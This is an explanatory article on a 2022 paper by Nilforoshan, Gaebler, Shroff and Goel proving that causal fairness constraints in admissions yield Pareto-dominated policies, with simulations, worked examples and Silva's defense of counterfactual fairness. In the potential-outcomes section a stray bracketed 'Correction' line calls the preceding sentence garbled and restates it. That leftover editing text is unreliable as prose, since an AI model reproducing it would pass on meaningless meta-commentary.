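# "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences": why causal fairness constraints lead to Pareto-dominated policies

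## The admissions problem and five causal definitions of fairness

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) is a machine learning paper by Hamed Nilforoshan, Johann Gaebler, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel. They proved that decision policies that satisfy common causal definitions of fairness are almost always Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy, with no more places to hand out, that every stakeholder in a broad class prefers. In their running example, a college that obeys such a definition has fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than it could have had. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of ten listed in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2022 outstanding paper award winners* (2022).

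A causal definition of fairness is a condition on decisions that refers to what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if the college had admitted an applicant it rejected, or if the applicant had belonged to another race. Older definitions make no such reference. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses two of them. Anti-classification bars an algorithm from using race, gender and similar traits as inputs. Classification parity requires some measure of error, such as the false positive rate, to be equal across groups. Neither accounts for cause and effect. Race can affect test scores through schooling, so an algorithm's decisions may depend on race even if race is not an input. A decision can also change the outcome used to calculate the error rate, since a student may graduate because the college admitted them.

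Researchers proposed causal definitions to fill these gaps. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that causal models make explicit the assumptions behind our intuitions about fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite fifteen works on the idea from 2017 to 2022, but far fewer people had asked what happens to applicants, borrowers or defendants once an institution imposes one of these definitions on its decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel had already given a reason to ask, arguing that the older definitions can hurt the groups they are meant to protect. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk and encourages harsher treatment of them.

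### The college and its applicants

In the model, a college decides whom to admit. It knows each applicant's features X, which here are a test score T and race A. Race is the protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts differential treatment based on it. There are two groups, a₀ and a₁. The target group is a₁, which one can think of as historically underrepresented in higher education.

A decision policy d(x) gives the probability of admission for an applicant with features x. A policy that admits everyone who scores above 60 and rejects everyone else has d(x) equal to 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, while a lottery gives everyone the same d(x). The decision itself is D, which is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. The college has a budget b, the largest share of applicants it may admit.

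The outcome of interest is whether the applicant eventually earns a degree, from this college or any other. Each applicant has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if admitted and Y(0) if rejected, and only one of them occurs. A rejected applicant may graduate elsewhere, so Y(0) is not necessarily failure. For simplicity, Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that every admitted student attends and that one applicant's outcome does not depend on decisions about the others. The second assumption leaves out any benefit students might get from having diverse classmates.

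A causal graph connects the variables, with an arrow from each cause to what it directly affects. Race affects educational opportunity, E, which affects academic preparation, M. Opportunity and preparation both affect the test score, and the college bases its decision on race and test score. Preparation and the admission decision determine the chance of graduating. The college does not observe opportunity or preparation.

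For the simulation, the team turned this graph into a population of 100,000 hypothetical applicants. A third of them belong to the target group. The budget is one half, which makes 50,000 places. Each variable follows a structural equation, a formula that computes it from its direct causes and a random term:

- Opportunity averages 1 in group a₀ and 0 in the target group, with a standard deviation of 1 in both.
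- Preparation equals opportunity plus a random term, again with a standard deviation of 1.
- The test score is 50, plus 4 times opportunity, plus 4 times preparation, plus the product of the two, plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.
- The chance of graduating is a logistic (S-shaped) function of preparation minus one half, with another half added back if the college admits the applicant.

These constants imply average scores of 60 in group a₀ and 51 in the target group. An applicant with preparation 0 has a 50% chance of earning a degree if admitted and about a 38% chance if rejected. At preparation 1, the chances are 73% and 62%. No arrow runs directly from race to preparation, test score or graduation, so all of the target group's disadvantage in this model comes through opportunity.

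### Definitions that limit the effect of decisions on disparities

The first family repairs classification parity by replacing observed outcomes with potential ones. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) show why this is needed with the example of a school that uses a model to predict who will fail an exam. Suppose that anyone who gets a tutor passes, but only boys get tutors because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, since some of the boys it correctly flagged passed because they had tutors.

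The same problem can make a fairness correction backfire. In synthetic data where one group was more likely to receive a helpful treatment, Coston and colleagues began with a model whose false negative rate, measured against untreated outcomes, was 0.50 in both groups. After they applied a standard method for equalizing the observed error rates, the rates against untreated outcomes diverged to 0.58 and 0.64, with the higher rate in the group less likely to be treated. This seems to be a good argument for using potential outcomes, whatever one thinks of the fairness definitions built from them.

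[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This is a good argument for potential outcomes, whatever one thinks of the definitions that use them."]

Coston and colleagues proposed counterfactual versions of several fairness criteria, and Nilforoshan and colleagues adapt two of them. The first is counterfactual predictive parity:

Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among those with". Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted must be the same in each race group. This requirement is appealing because if 60% of the rejected applicants from one group would have graduated, compared with 40% from the other, the college would seem to be wasting more talent in the first group. This definition is the least demanding of the five, and the general domination theorem does not cover it.

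Counterfactual equalized odds turns the condition around:

D ⊥ A | Y(1)

Counterfactual equalized odds requires the college to admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. Coston and colleagues stated this criterion and counterfactual predictive parity for predictions rather than decisions, and used Y(0), the outcome if nobody intervenes. That suits their main application, a child welfare hotline, where the call worker wants to know what will happen to a child without an investigation. A college wants to know how an applicant would do if admitted, so the definitions here use Y(1). The theorems extend to the Y(0) versions.

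Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that a single potential outcome cannot show how a decision affects someone. Two applicants who would both graduate if admitted may differ a great deal: one would have graduated anyway, the other only with this college's help. Their criterion compares people who match on both potential outcomes. With a further set of features W held fixed, it becomes conditional principal fairness:

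D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), W

W is a reduced version of X, such as a band of test scores. Applicants within each band fall into four groups: those who would graduate whether or not they are admitted, only if admitted, only if rejected, or in neither case. Within each group, the college must admit the same share of applicants from every race.

Principal fairness differs from equalized odds, as Imai and Jiang show with the example of a judge who decides whom to detain before trial. In both groups, the judge detains 80% of the people who would reoffend regardless and 50% of those who would reoffend only if released. Principal fairness holds. Yet among everyone who would reoffend if released, the judge detains about 66% of one group and 62% of the other, because a larger share of these people in the first group would reoffend regardless. Imai and Jiang also warn that if W is a close proxy for race,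 a rule can meet the condition and still discriminate.

### Definitions that limit the effect of race on decisions

The second family repairs anti-classification. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone will overcharge them without ever looking at race. Kusner and colleagues therefore call a decision fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person belonged to a different group. For admissions, counterfactual fairness reads:

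E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]

E[·] is an average, and D(a′) is the decision the applicant would have received had their race been a′. Computing D(a′) means inferring the applicant's background factors from what is known about the applicant, setting race to a′ in the causal model, and recalculating everything downstream of race.

In their conference slides, Nilforoshan and colleagues describe three majority applicants who each scored 95. If they had belonged to the minority, they would have had fewer educational opportunities and scored 80, 90 and 85. Counterfactual fairness requires the admission rate of the real applicants to equal the rate for their counterfactual selves. Under mild conditions, this requirement forces the college in this model to run a lottery.

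Coston and colleagues challenge this intuition with the example of a girl who is likely to fail because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If we treat her as if she had been male all along, she no longer seems to need a tutor, but she does need one because of the discrimination. It is also unclear what it means to change a person's race. Experimenters sometimes avoid this problem by changing only perceived race, for instance through the name on a job application. This captures the direct influence of race on a decision, but not its influence through years of schooling.

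Path-specific fairness relaxes counterfactual fairness by blocking only some of the causal paths from race to the decision. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths, and which paths are disallowed depends on the domain. For example, gender may legitimately affect hiring through a fitness test in construction, but not in accounting. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. The paper treats that path as fair, but counterfactual fairness would block it too.

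Write Π for the set of blocked paths. The condition is then:

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

The term on the left is the average decision when race changes to a′ along the paths in Π and keeps its actual value along all other paths. If Π contains every path and W is all of X, this definition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Suppose the college accepts that race may influence its decisions through preparation, and also wants to consider race directly for affirmative action. It objects only to the path A → E → T → D, which may reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the test. Take an applicant from group a₀ whose random terms are all zero, and apply the simulation's equations:

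| | Actual race | Race changed along A → E → T → D | Race changed along every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test score | 59 | 54 | 50 |
| Race the college sees | a₀ | a₀ | a₁ |

The middle column shows the path-specific counterfactual. Changing race lowers opportunity from 1 to 0, but preparation stays at 1 because the arrow from opportunity to preparation is not on the path. The test score combines the new opportunity with the old preparation, giving 50 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 54. The direct arrow from race to decision is not on the path either, so the college treats the applicant as a member of group a₀ who scored 54.

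Fairness constrains the average decision over everyone with the same W, so this one person can receive different decisions at 59 and at 54. If W is all of X, the average is over everyone in group a₀ who scored 59. These people have different counterfactual scores. For example, someone with opportunity 1, preparation 0 and five points of luck also scores 59 but drops only to 55.

### What the stakeholders want

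A fairness definition rarely picks out a single policy. Admitting every applicant with probability b satisfies four of the five, all but counterfactual predictive parity, and few colleges would want to do it. To find out what a definition costs, one has to look for the best policy it allows, and that takes some measure of "best". Nilforoshan and colleagues use this utility for admitting an applicant with features x:

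u(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] + λ · 1(target group)

The first term is the applicant's chance of graduating if admitted, not the increase in that chance due to admission, so a student who would have graduated anywhere counts in full. The second term adds λ if the applicant belongs to the target group. The total utility of an admitted class is the expected number of degrees plus λ times the number of target-group students.

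λ expresses how many expected degrees a stakeholder would give up for one more student from the target group. At λ = 1/4, the value in the simulation, a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as another applicant with a 75% chance. The best policy under a given definition is the one that maximizes E[d(X) · u(X)] while satisfying both the definition and the budget. When the features and outcomes take finitely many values and their joint distribution is known, including any counterfactuals the definition uses, linear programming finds that policy efficiently. In practice, estimating those quantities is the hard part.

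Different values of λ represent different preferences. An administrator who cares only about degrees has λ = 0, while a colleague with a strong commitment to diversity might have λ = 1. They will disagree about how to rank many applicants from different groups, but will always agree on how to rank two applicants from the same group. The model excludes anyone with a negative λ, who would value an applicant less for belonging to the target group.

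## Why the constrained policies are Pareto dominated

The college's stakeholders disagree about λ, so no single policy is best for all of them, but they can still agree that some policies are worse than others. A policy is Pareto dominated if some feasible alternative is worse for no stakeholder and better for at least one. It is strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder strictly prefers the alternative. The policies that are not Pareto dominated make up the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means favoring some stakeholders' values of λ over others'.

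Each of the college's stakeholders values an admitted class at G + λN, where G is the expected number of graduates, N is the number of target-group students, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight the stakeholder places on N. One policy strongly dominates another if it has a higher value for every λ. It must therefore produce more graduates, since only G counts when λ = 0, and it cannot admit fewer target-group students, since it would then have a lower value when λ is large enough. The college can usually increase both numbers by giving up a little of the gain in graduates to admit more target-group students.

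The theorems cover a wider class of stakeholders. Nilforoshan and colleagues call a set of stakeholders consistent modulo group if it meets two conditions:

- They agree on whom it is worth admitting at all, meaning that u(x) has the same sign for all of them.
- They rank any two applicants from the same group in the same order.

Stakeholders can disagree to any extent about how applicants from different groups compare, and about how much better one applicant is than another, as long as they rank the applicants within each group in the same order. Real stakeholders may not agree even this much.

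### Swapping places within a group

For such stakeholders, every Pareto efficient policy is a multiple threshold policy (Proposition 1). Such a policy sets a utility cutoff for each group, admits everyone above their group's cutoff, and rejects everyone below it.

A lottery illustrates why the constrained policies are Pareto dominated. Suppose one group has 1,000 applicants, with graduation chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the college admits each of them with probability 1/2. It expects to admit 500 students, of whom 250 graduate. If it lowers the admission probability to 3/8 for applicants with a graduation chance below one half and raises it to 5/8 for the rest, it still expects to admit 500, but about 281 of them graduate. If it admits only the top half, it expects 375 graduates.

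The general proof uses the same swap. If a policy is not a multiple threshold policy, then in some group there is a utility level t such that the college admits some people below t and rejects some above it. Let m₁ be the share of applicants who are in this group, below t and admitted, and m₂ the share who are in this group, above t and rejected. A new policy multiplies the group's admission probabilities below t by 1 − m₂ and its rejection probabilities above t by 1 − m₁. This removes m₁ · m₂ places below t and adds as many above. Everyone in the class of stakeholders prefers the new policy, because they all rank applicants within a group the same way. The number of students admitted from each group stays the same, so the stakeholders' disagreements about the groups don't affect this preference.

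Everyone would also prefer that the college turn away applicants who are not worth admitting and fill empty places with applicants who are. An undominated policy must therefore use its whole budget, unless there are too few applicants worth admitting.

Not every multiple threshold policy is efficient. Suppose the college requires a higher chance of graduation from the target group than from group a₀. It could replace its weakest a₀ students with stronger target-group applicants it had rejected, which would increase both graduations and diversity. The college's frontier consists of policies that set the target group's threshold at or below the threshold for a₀.

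### More equations than cutoffs

By Theorem 1, any feasible policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. To prove this, given Proposition 1, it is enough to show that multiple threshold policies almost never satisfy these definitions, which follows from a counting argument.

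With two groups, the college chooses two cutoffs. Counterfactual equalized odds imposes two equations: admission rates must be equal across the two groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The budget adds a third equation, and three equations in two unknowns normally have no solution.

For example, let r be an applicant's chance of graduating if admitted. In group a₀, r is uniform between 0 and 1. In group a₁ it has density 2(1 − r), so low chances are more common. With cutoffs t₀ and t₁, the college admits these shares:

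| | Group a₀ | Group a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Of would-be graduates | 1 − t₀² | 1 − 3t₁² + 2t₁³ |
| Of would-be non-graduates | (1 − t₀)² | (1 − t₁)³ |

For any t₁, one can find the t₀ that equalizes the top row. The bottom row then comes out unequal:

| Cutoff in a₀ | Cutoff in a₁ | Would-be graduates admitted, both groups | Would-be non-graduates admitted, a₀ | Would-be non-graduates admitted, a₁ |
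|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.395 | 0.25 | 84.4% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
| 0.707 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 8.6% | 12.5% |
| 0.919 | 0.75 | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

No pair of cutoffs strictly between 0 and 1 equalizes both rows. With q = √(1 − t₁), the two equations reduce to q³ − 3q + 2 = 0, which factors as (q − 1)²(q + 2) = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is q = 1, which means admitting everyone. The definition therefore rules out every sensible cutoff policy, even without the budget constraint.

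Admission rates average over everyone on either side of the cutoff, including people far from it, so they depend on the shape of each group's distribution. The mismatch therefore does not mean that the college treats anyone badly at the cutoff. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

The other two definitions impose at least as many equations. Conditional principal fairness requires two groups to have equal admission rates for each combination of Y(0), Y(1) and W, which gives four equations even if W is constant. Path-specific fairness adds at least one equation for each value of W, and the theorem assumes W takes at least two values.

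### What "almost every" means

The equations can happen to have a solution for some distributions, so the theorem covers only "almost every" distribution. If the features and outcomes take finitely many values, a distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The possible lists form a solid shape with an ordinary volume, and "almost every" means all of them except a set with zero volume, just as a line drawn across a square has zero area.

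With continuous test scores, the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions, and no measure on it has all the useful properties of volume. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore use the theory of prevalence, which mathematicians developed to define negligible sets without such a measure. Roughly, a set is negligible if one can choose a finite number of directions so that, from any starting point, the combinations of those directions that lead into the set have zero volume.

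The proof for counterfactual equalized odds uses this idea. It starts with a distribution for which some efficient policy might satisfy the definition. The definition requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, so if the college lowers one group's cutoff, it must lower the other's. The budget then fixes both cutoffs, leaving only one candidate policy.

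Next, the proof changes the distribution slightly by moving some would-be non-graduates in one group across the cutoff, while leaving the would-be graduates alone. These changes keep the candidate policy the same, but the admission rate among that group's non-graduates shifts with the size of the change. It can therefore match the other group's rate for at most one size, which is a single point of zero length on the line of possible sizes. The theory of prevalence then combines the results for these lines into a statement about the whole space of distributions.

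The negligible set does contain some cases. For example, if graduation chances had the same distribution in both groups, a single cutoff would satisfy counterfactual equalized odds and lie on the frontier. But a small change to either group would generally make the distributions differ.

### Cases the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 assumes that no sizable block of people shares exactly the same utility. Nilforoshan and colleagues give an example showing that the theorem can fail without this assumption. Half of the applicants have a utility of exactly 1, the rest have utilities spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the college can admit three quarters of all applicants. It admits everyone above 1 and fills the remaining places from the block at 1. Stakeholders do not care whom it picks from the block, so it can set a different admission probability there for each combination of group and predicted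 outcome. This lets it satisfy every equation in the fairness constraint. The same holds for all distributions close enough to this one.

This exception arises only when features predict the outcome even among people with equal utility. That cannot happen within a group under the college's own utility, because two applicants from the same group with equal utility have the same chance of graduating. The exception seems more likely to matter when stakeholders score people coarsely and ignore useful information.

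Two other gaps became apparent in 2023, when Corbett-Davies and Goel published a much longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, with Gaebler, Nilforoshan and Shroff as co-authors. One is that the proof does not work if W includes race, and therefore if W is all of X. The proof thus does not cover counterfactual fairness, which needs a separate theorem about lotteries.

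The other gap is that Theorem 1 treats utility as a fixed function of the features while the distribution of applicants varies. But the college's utility includes the chance of graduating, which is part of that distribution. Corbett-Davies and Goel left the general proof for such utilities open. They proved a version for the college's utility when graduation chances in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1. For almost every choice of the parameters, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. Both distributions in the example above belong to this family.

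### Counterfactual predictive parity

With two groups, counterfactual predictive parity imposes only one equation, which requires rejected applicants in both groups to have the same chance of graduating if admitted. The budget adds a second equation. An efficient policy has two cutoffs, one for each group, so it can sometimes satisfy both equations.

Proposition 2 shows that, in a common case, any policy with counterfactual predictive parity is strongly Pareto dominated. It assumes that graduation chances follow a beta distribution in each group, with a lower mean in the target group. It also assumes that both groups have the same value of v, a parameter that controls how tightly the chances cluster around the mean. The 2022 version also required v to exceed 2 and both means to exceed 1/v, but Corbett-Davies and Goel require only that v be positive.

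The earlier example does not quite fit these assumptions, because v differs between its groups, but it illustrates the problem. With cutoffs of 0.444 in group a₀ and 0.5 in group a₁, the average graduation chance among rejected applicants is 22.2% in both groups. Low chances are more common in a₁, the disadvantaged group, so parity forces the college to set a higher bar there and reject stronger applicants to bring the average up. The college could replace an a₀ student who has a 45% chance with a rejected a₁ applicant who has a 49% chance, and everyone with λ ≥ 0 would prefer the result.

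A policy with this kind of parity may not exist. If the budget is tiny, the college rejects nearly everyone, so the graduation rate of each group's rejected applicants is close to that of the whole group.

### The simulated college

For their simulated population, Nilforoshan and colleagues computed the best policy for a stakeholder with λ = 1/4 under each of the five definitions. They plotted the expected number of graduates against the expected number of target-group students, and traced the frontier by varying the two cutoffs. All five policies fell below the frontier, so for each one, some feasible policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

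Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness did especially badly, since the best policy under either one was a lottery with a 1/2 chance of admission.

A best policy for λ = 1/4 need not be the best for other stakeholders, so some other policy under the same definition might still reach the frontier. In a 2023 simulation of one million applicants, with places for a quarter of them, Corbett-Davies and Goel mapped every feasible policy that satisfies each of the five definitions. None of these policies reached the frontier.

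### Older definitions and diabetes screening

Nilforoshan and colleagues show that the counting argument does not depend on causation and also applies to ordinary equalized odds, which groups people by the outcome that actually occurred. With two groups, demographic parity (equal rates of positive decisions in each group) and equal false positive rates each impose only one equation. Like counterfactual predictive parity, they can be compatible with the frontier.

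Both definitions fare worse when there is no budget and everyone agrees on what a good decision is. Costs and benefits then fix the cutoff, leaving nothing to adjust. Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, no utility-maximizing policy satisfies either definition.

Their example is diabetes screening. A blood test costs time and money, but early treatment has large benefits. If those benefits are 50 times the cost of the test, it makes sense to screen anyone with a risk above 2%. They use a threshold of 1.5%, based on medical recommendations, and estimate risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 US adults. Diabetes is more common among Asian Americans (11%) than among White Americans (9%), and the threshold leads to these screening rates:

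| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Screened at the 1.5% threshold | 81% | 69% |
| Screened among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |
| Threshold needed to screen 75% of each group | 2.2% | 1% |

The policy violates both definitions. Demographic parity at 75% would deny the test to Asian Americans with a risk between 1.5% and 2.2%, who would benefit from it. It would also test White Americans with a risk between 1% and 1.5%, for whom the test is not worthwhile. Some people in both groups would be worse off, and nobody would be better off.

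Leaving race out of the risk estimate causes a similar problem. At the same age and body mass index, Asian patients have a higher risk than White patients, so a race-blind threshold of 1.5% works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. There may still be reasons to leave race out. *Designing equitable algorithms*, a later article that draws on the 2023 paper, mentions the danger that including race could encourage biological determinism.

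### How much is lost

Theorem 1 does not establish how large the loss is. The better policy might produce one more graduate or a thousand more, so the practical case against a constraint depends on the data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel give one estimate, using synthetic data that closely mirror a hospital's records. A care program has about 1,000 places for roughly 50,000 patients, and the hospital wants to enroll those who will have high medical costs. If it picks the patients most likely to have high costs, it enrolls 758 high-cost patients, and 205 of all those enrolled are Black. If it also equalizes false negative rates, so that it misses the same share of high-cost patients in each race group, it enrolls only slightly fewer high-cost patients (747), but the number of Black patients drops by almost half, to 113. This happens because Black patients in these data have high costs more often,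 so equalizing the rates requires a higher risk threshold for them.

Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients have lower costs, and the effect reverses. Equalizing the rates in this group enrolls more Black patients than selecting the patients most likely to have high costs would. Some stakeholders would welcome that, but Corbett-Davies and Goel see no reason to prefer it to the other efficient policies.

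The theorem also concerns exact equality, whereas some researchers only require the gap between groups to stay below a set tolerance. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that the spirit of their critique still applies to approximate constraints, but they do not prove a theorem about them. In the earlier example, cutoffs of 0.707 and 0.5 admit equal shares of would-be graduates, but the shares of would-be non-graduates they admit differ by 3.9 percentage points. That policy is on the frontier because it is the best one for a stakeholder with λ of about 0.21 and a budget that these cutoffs exactly use up. Exact counterfactual equalized odds forbids it, but a rule that tolerated a gap of five points would allow it.

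## Why counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to stay the same had their race been different. Theorem 1 does not cover this constraint, but Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a stronger result for it in a second theorem. Under mild conditions, the only counterfactually fair policy gives every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score.

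### Two groups and two scores

Suppose every applicant scores either high or low. Race affects scores, but it affects some people more than others, so someone who scores high in one group might have scored high or low in the other:

| Applicant | Chance of a high score in the other group | Chance of a low score in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| a₀, high score | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a₀, low score | 0.2 | 0.8 |
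| a₁, high score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a₁, low score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A policy here consists of four admission probabilities. For applicants in a₀, counterfactual fairness requires:

d(a₀, high) = 0.6 · d(a₁, high) + 0.4 · d(a₁, low)

d(a₀, low) = 0.2 · d(a₁, high) + 0.8 · d(a₁, low)

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap in admission chances between high and low scorers in a₀ must be 0.4 times the gap in a₁. The same subtraction for a₁ shows that its gap must be 0.3 times the gap in a₀. The gap in a₀ therefore equals 0.12 times itself, so both gaps are zero. Each chance in a₀ is also an average of the chances in a₁, so every applicant has the same chance of admission and the college has to run a lottery.

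Even if the multipliers were 0.99 instead of 0.4 and 0.3, both gaps would still have to be zero. If each of the four equations only has to hold to within five percentage points, high scorers can have some advantage, but at most 15 points in a₀ and about 14 points in a₁.

### The general theorem

Theorem 2 applies when the features take finitely many values. Let Z be a summary of an applicant's features that would stay the same if their race changed. Suppose that any applicant, had they been of another race, could have had any of the feature values found among applicants of that race with the same Z. Then a counterfactually fair policy can depend only on Z.

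In the college's case, the only feature besides race is the test score, which race affects, so Z contains no information. The proof starts with an applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires that chance to equal a weighted average of the chances in the other racial group, with a positive weight on every score. An average can equal the maximum only if every number in it does, so everyone in the other group has the highest chance too. Everyone else in the applicant's own group has a chance that is an average over the other group, so they also have the highest chance. The proof doesn't use the budget or anyone's preferences.

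If the college also knows each applicant's age, and age has no causal connection to race, Z can be age. A fair policy could then favor 18-year-olds over 25-year-olds, but not high scorers over low scorers of the same age. Nilforoshan and colleagues call this a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics.

The theorem does not apply if changing race shifts every score by the same constant c. The college can then set the two groups' cutoffs c points apart, so everyone would get the same decision in either group. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because race probably affects scores in complex ways that vary between people.

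The paper's simulation comes close to this exception, because its lottery depends on one small term in the score equation, the product of opportunity and preparation. Moving an applicant from a₀ to a₁ lowers both opportunity and preparation by 1. With the product term, the score falls by 7 plus the sum of the applicant's original opportunity and preparation, which differs from person to person. Without it, every score would fall by 8. Cutoffs of 58 in a₀ and 50 in a₁ would then be counterfactually fair and fill all 50,000 places. They would also lie on the Pareto frontier, as the best policy for a stakeholder with λ of about 0.2.

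### One lottery or two

Nilforoshan and colleagues also apply Theorem 2 to path-specific fairness, blocking only the path A → E → T → D and letting W be all of X. They again conclude that there must be a single lottery for everyone, but this does not quite follow from their definition. The blocked path does not include the direct arrow from race to the decision, so in their worked example the college still sees the applicant's real race, along with a changed score. The proof instead uses features in which both race and the score have changed. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their three co-authors kept both treatments of race in 2023.

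If the worked example is right, fairness compares applicants in a₀ only with other applicants in a₀. The averaging argument still implies that everyone within a group has the same chance of admission, but the chance can differ between the two groups. In the simulation, the stakeholder with λ = 1/4 would prefer different chances to a single lottery, because a target-group applicant is worth 0.75 to them on average and any other applicant about 0.68. They would admit the whole target group and a random quarter of the other applicants.

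This policy is still Pareto dominated. The college has places for half the applicants and the target group makes up a third, so the college cannot fill its places exactly by admitting whole groups. It must use a lottery in at least one group, and every stakeholder would prefer that it admit the strongest applicants in that group instead.

Blocking the direct arrow as well would remove the inconsistency, but then the college could no longer consider race directly for affirmative action. Full counterfactual fairness leaves no choice about the direct arrow, because it blocks every path.

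### Silva's defense

Ricardo Silva, who introduced counterfactual fairness with three coauthors in 2017, defended it against several criticisms in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He responds to three other papers and does not cite Nilforoshan and colleagues, but his defense also applies to their result.

Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a filter on the information a predictor may use. Modelers can use whatever passes through the filter to predict as accurately as possible, and can add other constraints. A coin flip would also be counterfactually fair, but it would predict poorly. Silva writes that anyone who expects the definition alone to settle resource allocation or Pareto optimality has "seriously misunderstood it".

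On this view, a college would first predict an outcome for each applicant, such as their first-year average, and then allocate places by a separate rule, which could include a minimum intake from a particular background. Places are scarce, so admitting one applicant affects the others, whereas counterfactual fairness is defined for each applicant separately. Silva acknowledges that the 2017 paper's abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably. Nilforoshan and colleagues noted this ambiguity in the literature and chose to study decisions.

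This is a good reason not to judge the definition as a complete admissions policy, but it does not avoid Theorem 2. The averaging argument works for any number the college calculates from an applicant's features, including a predicted grade. In the example with two scores, a counterfactually fair prediction would be the same for everyone, so the college could not use it to rank applicants.

Silva also suggests using ordinary predictions to screen out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by their fair scores. This could improve outcomes, but the final decisions would generally not be counterfactually fair.

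### Using latent factors

The two formalisms differ in what a decision or prediction can depend on. For Nilforoshan and colleagues, a decision depends on observed features and a random number independent of everything about the applicant. Silva's predictor can also depend on latent error terms, which are the unobserved random terms in the structural equations, or on the scores the applicant would have had in each group. Neither the error terms nor this set of scores would change if the applicant's race changed, so any prediction based only on them is counterfactually fair.

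Silva illustrates this with two law school applicants who have the same grades, one of whom has a severe disability. A predictor could add together the grades each applicant would have had with and without the disability. The disabled applicant would score at least as high as the other, because the disabled applicant would have done at least as well without the disability.

In the example with two scores, suppose the college admits everyone who would score high whichever group they belonged to. It would admit 60% of high scorers from a₀, 80% of high scorers from a₁, and no low scorers. This rule is counterfactually fair and is not a lottery.

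But the college sees only race and the actual score, so it cannot follow that policy. If it instead admits a random 60% of high scorers from a₀ and a random 80% from a₁, the policy is no longer fair. Had the high scorers from a₀ belonged to a₁, 60% of them would have scored high and the college would have admitted 80% of those, so their chance of admission would have been 48%, not 60%. Low scorers from a₁ have no chance of admission, but would have had a 30% chance in a₀.

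Latent factors can help if the college can work them out from race and test score. This is possible when race shifts every score by a constant, which is the exception to Theorem 2. They can also help if the college observes something else that predicts graduation and is not affected by race. Such information becomes part of Z, and the policy may depend on it. Otherwise, any guess the college makes about the latent factors depends only on the observed features and perhaps some independent noise, so Theorem 2 still applies.

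### Can anyone know the counterfactuals?

To check whether a policy is counterfactually fair, the college needs to know how applicants would have scored if they had belonged to another racial group. Some researchers doubt that this question has a clear meaning, because nobody can change an applicant's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation".

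Whether counterfactual fairness requires a lottery depends on what it means to change an applicant's race. If only the race on the application form changes, test scores stay the same and counterfactual fairness reduces to race-blind admissions, so the college can use a single cutoff for everyone. Counterfactual fairness requires a lottery only if changing race also changes the applicant's earlier life, and with it their test score.

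Silva describes the argument that race is too complex to be a cause as an "old favorite zombie". Silva also quotes a remark that many of the statisticians who make this argument have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race affects test scores. Neither point explains what changing race should mean, but Silva refers readers to a more careful discussion of the problem.

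Even if everyone agreed on what it means to change a person's group, data might not determine the effect. Silva compares two causal models. In one, a person has the same error term whatever their group, so changing group shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. In the other, the error term can differ between groups. Silva points out that no experiment can distinguish these models, because we can't observe the same person's outcome in both groups.

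In the simulated college without the product term, let ρ be the correlation between how far an applicant's score is from the average in a₀ and how far it would be from the average in a₁. If ρ is exactly 1, the cutoffs of 58 and 50 are counterfactually fair, but if ρ is 0.99, only a lottery is. The observed scores could be identical in both cases.

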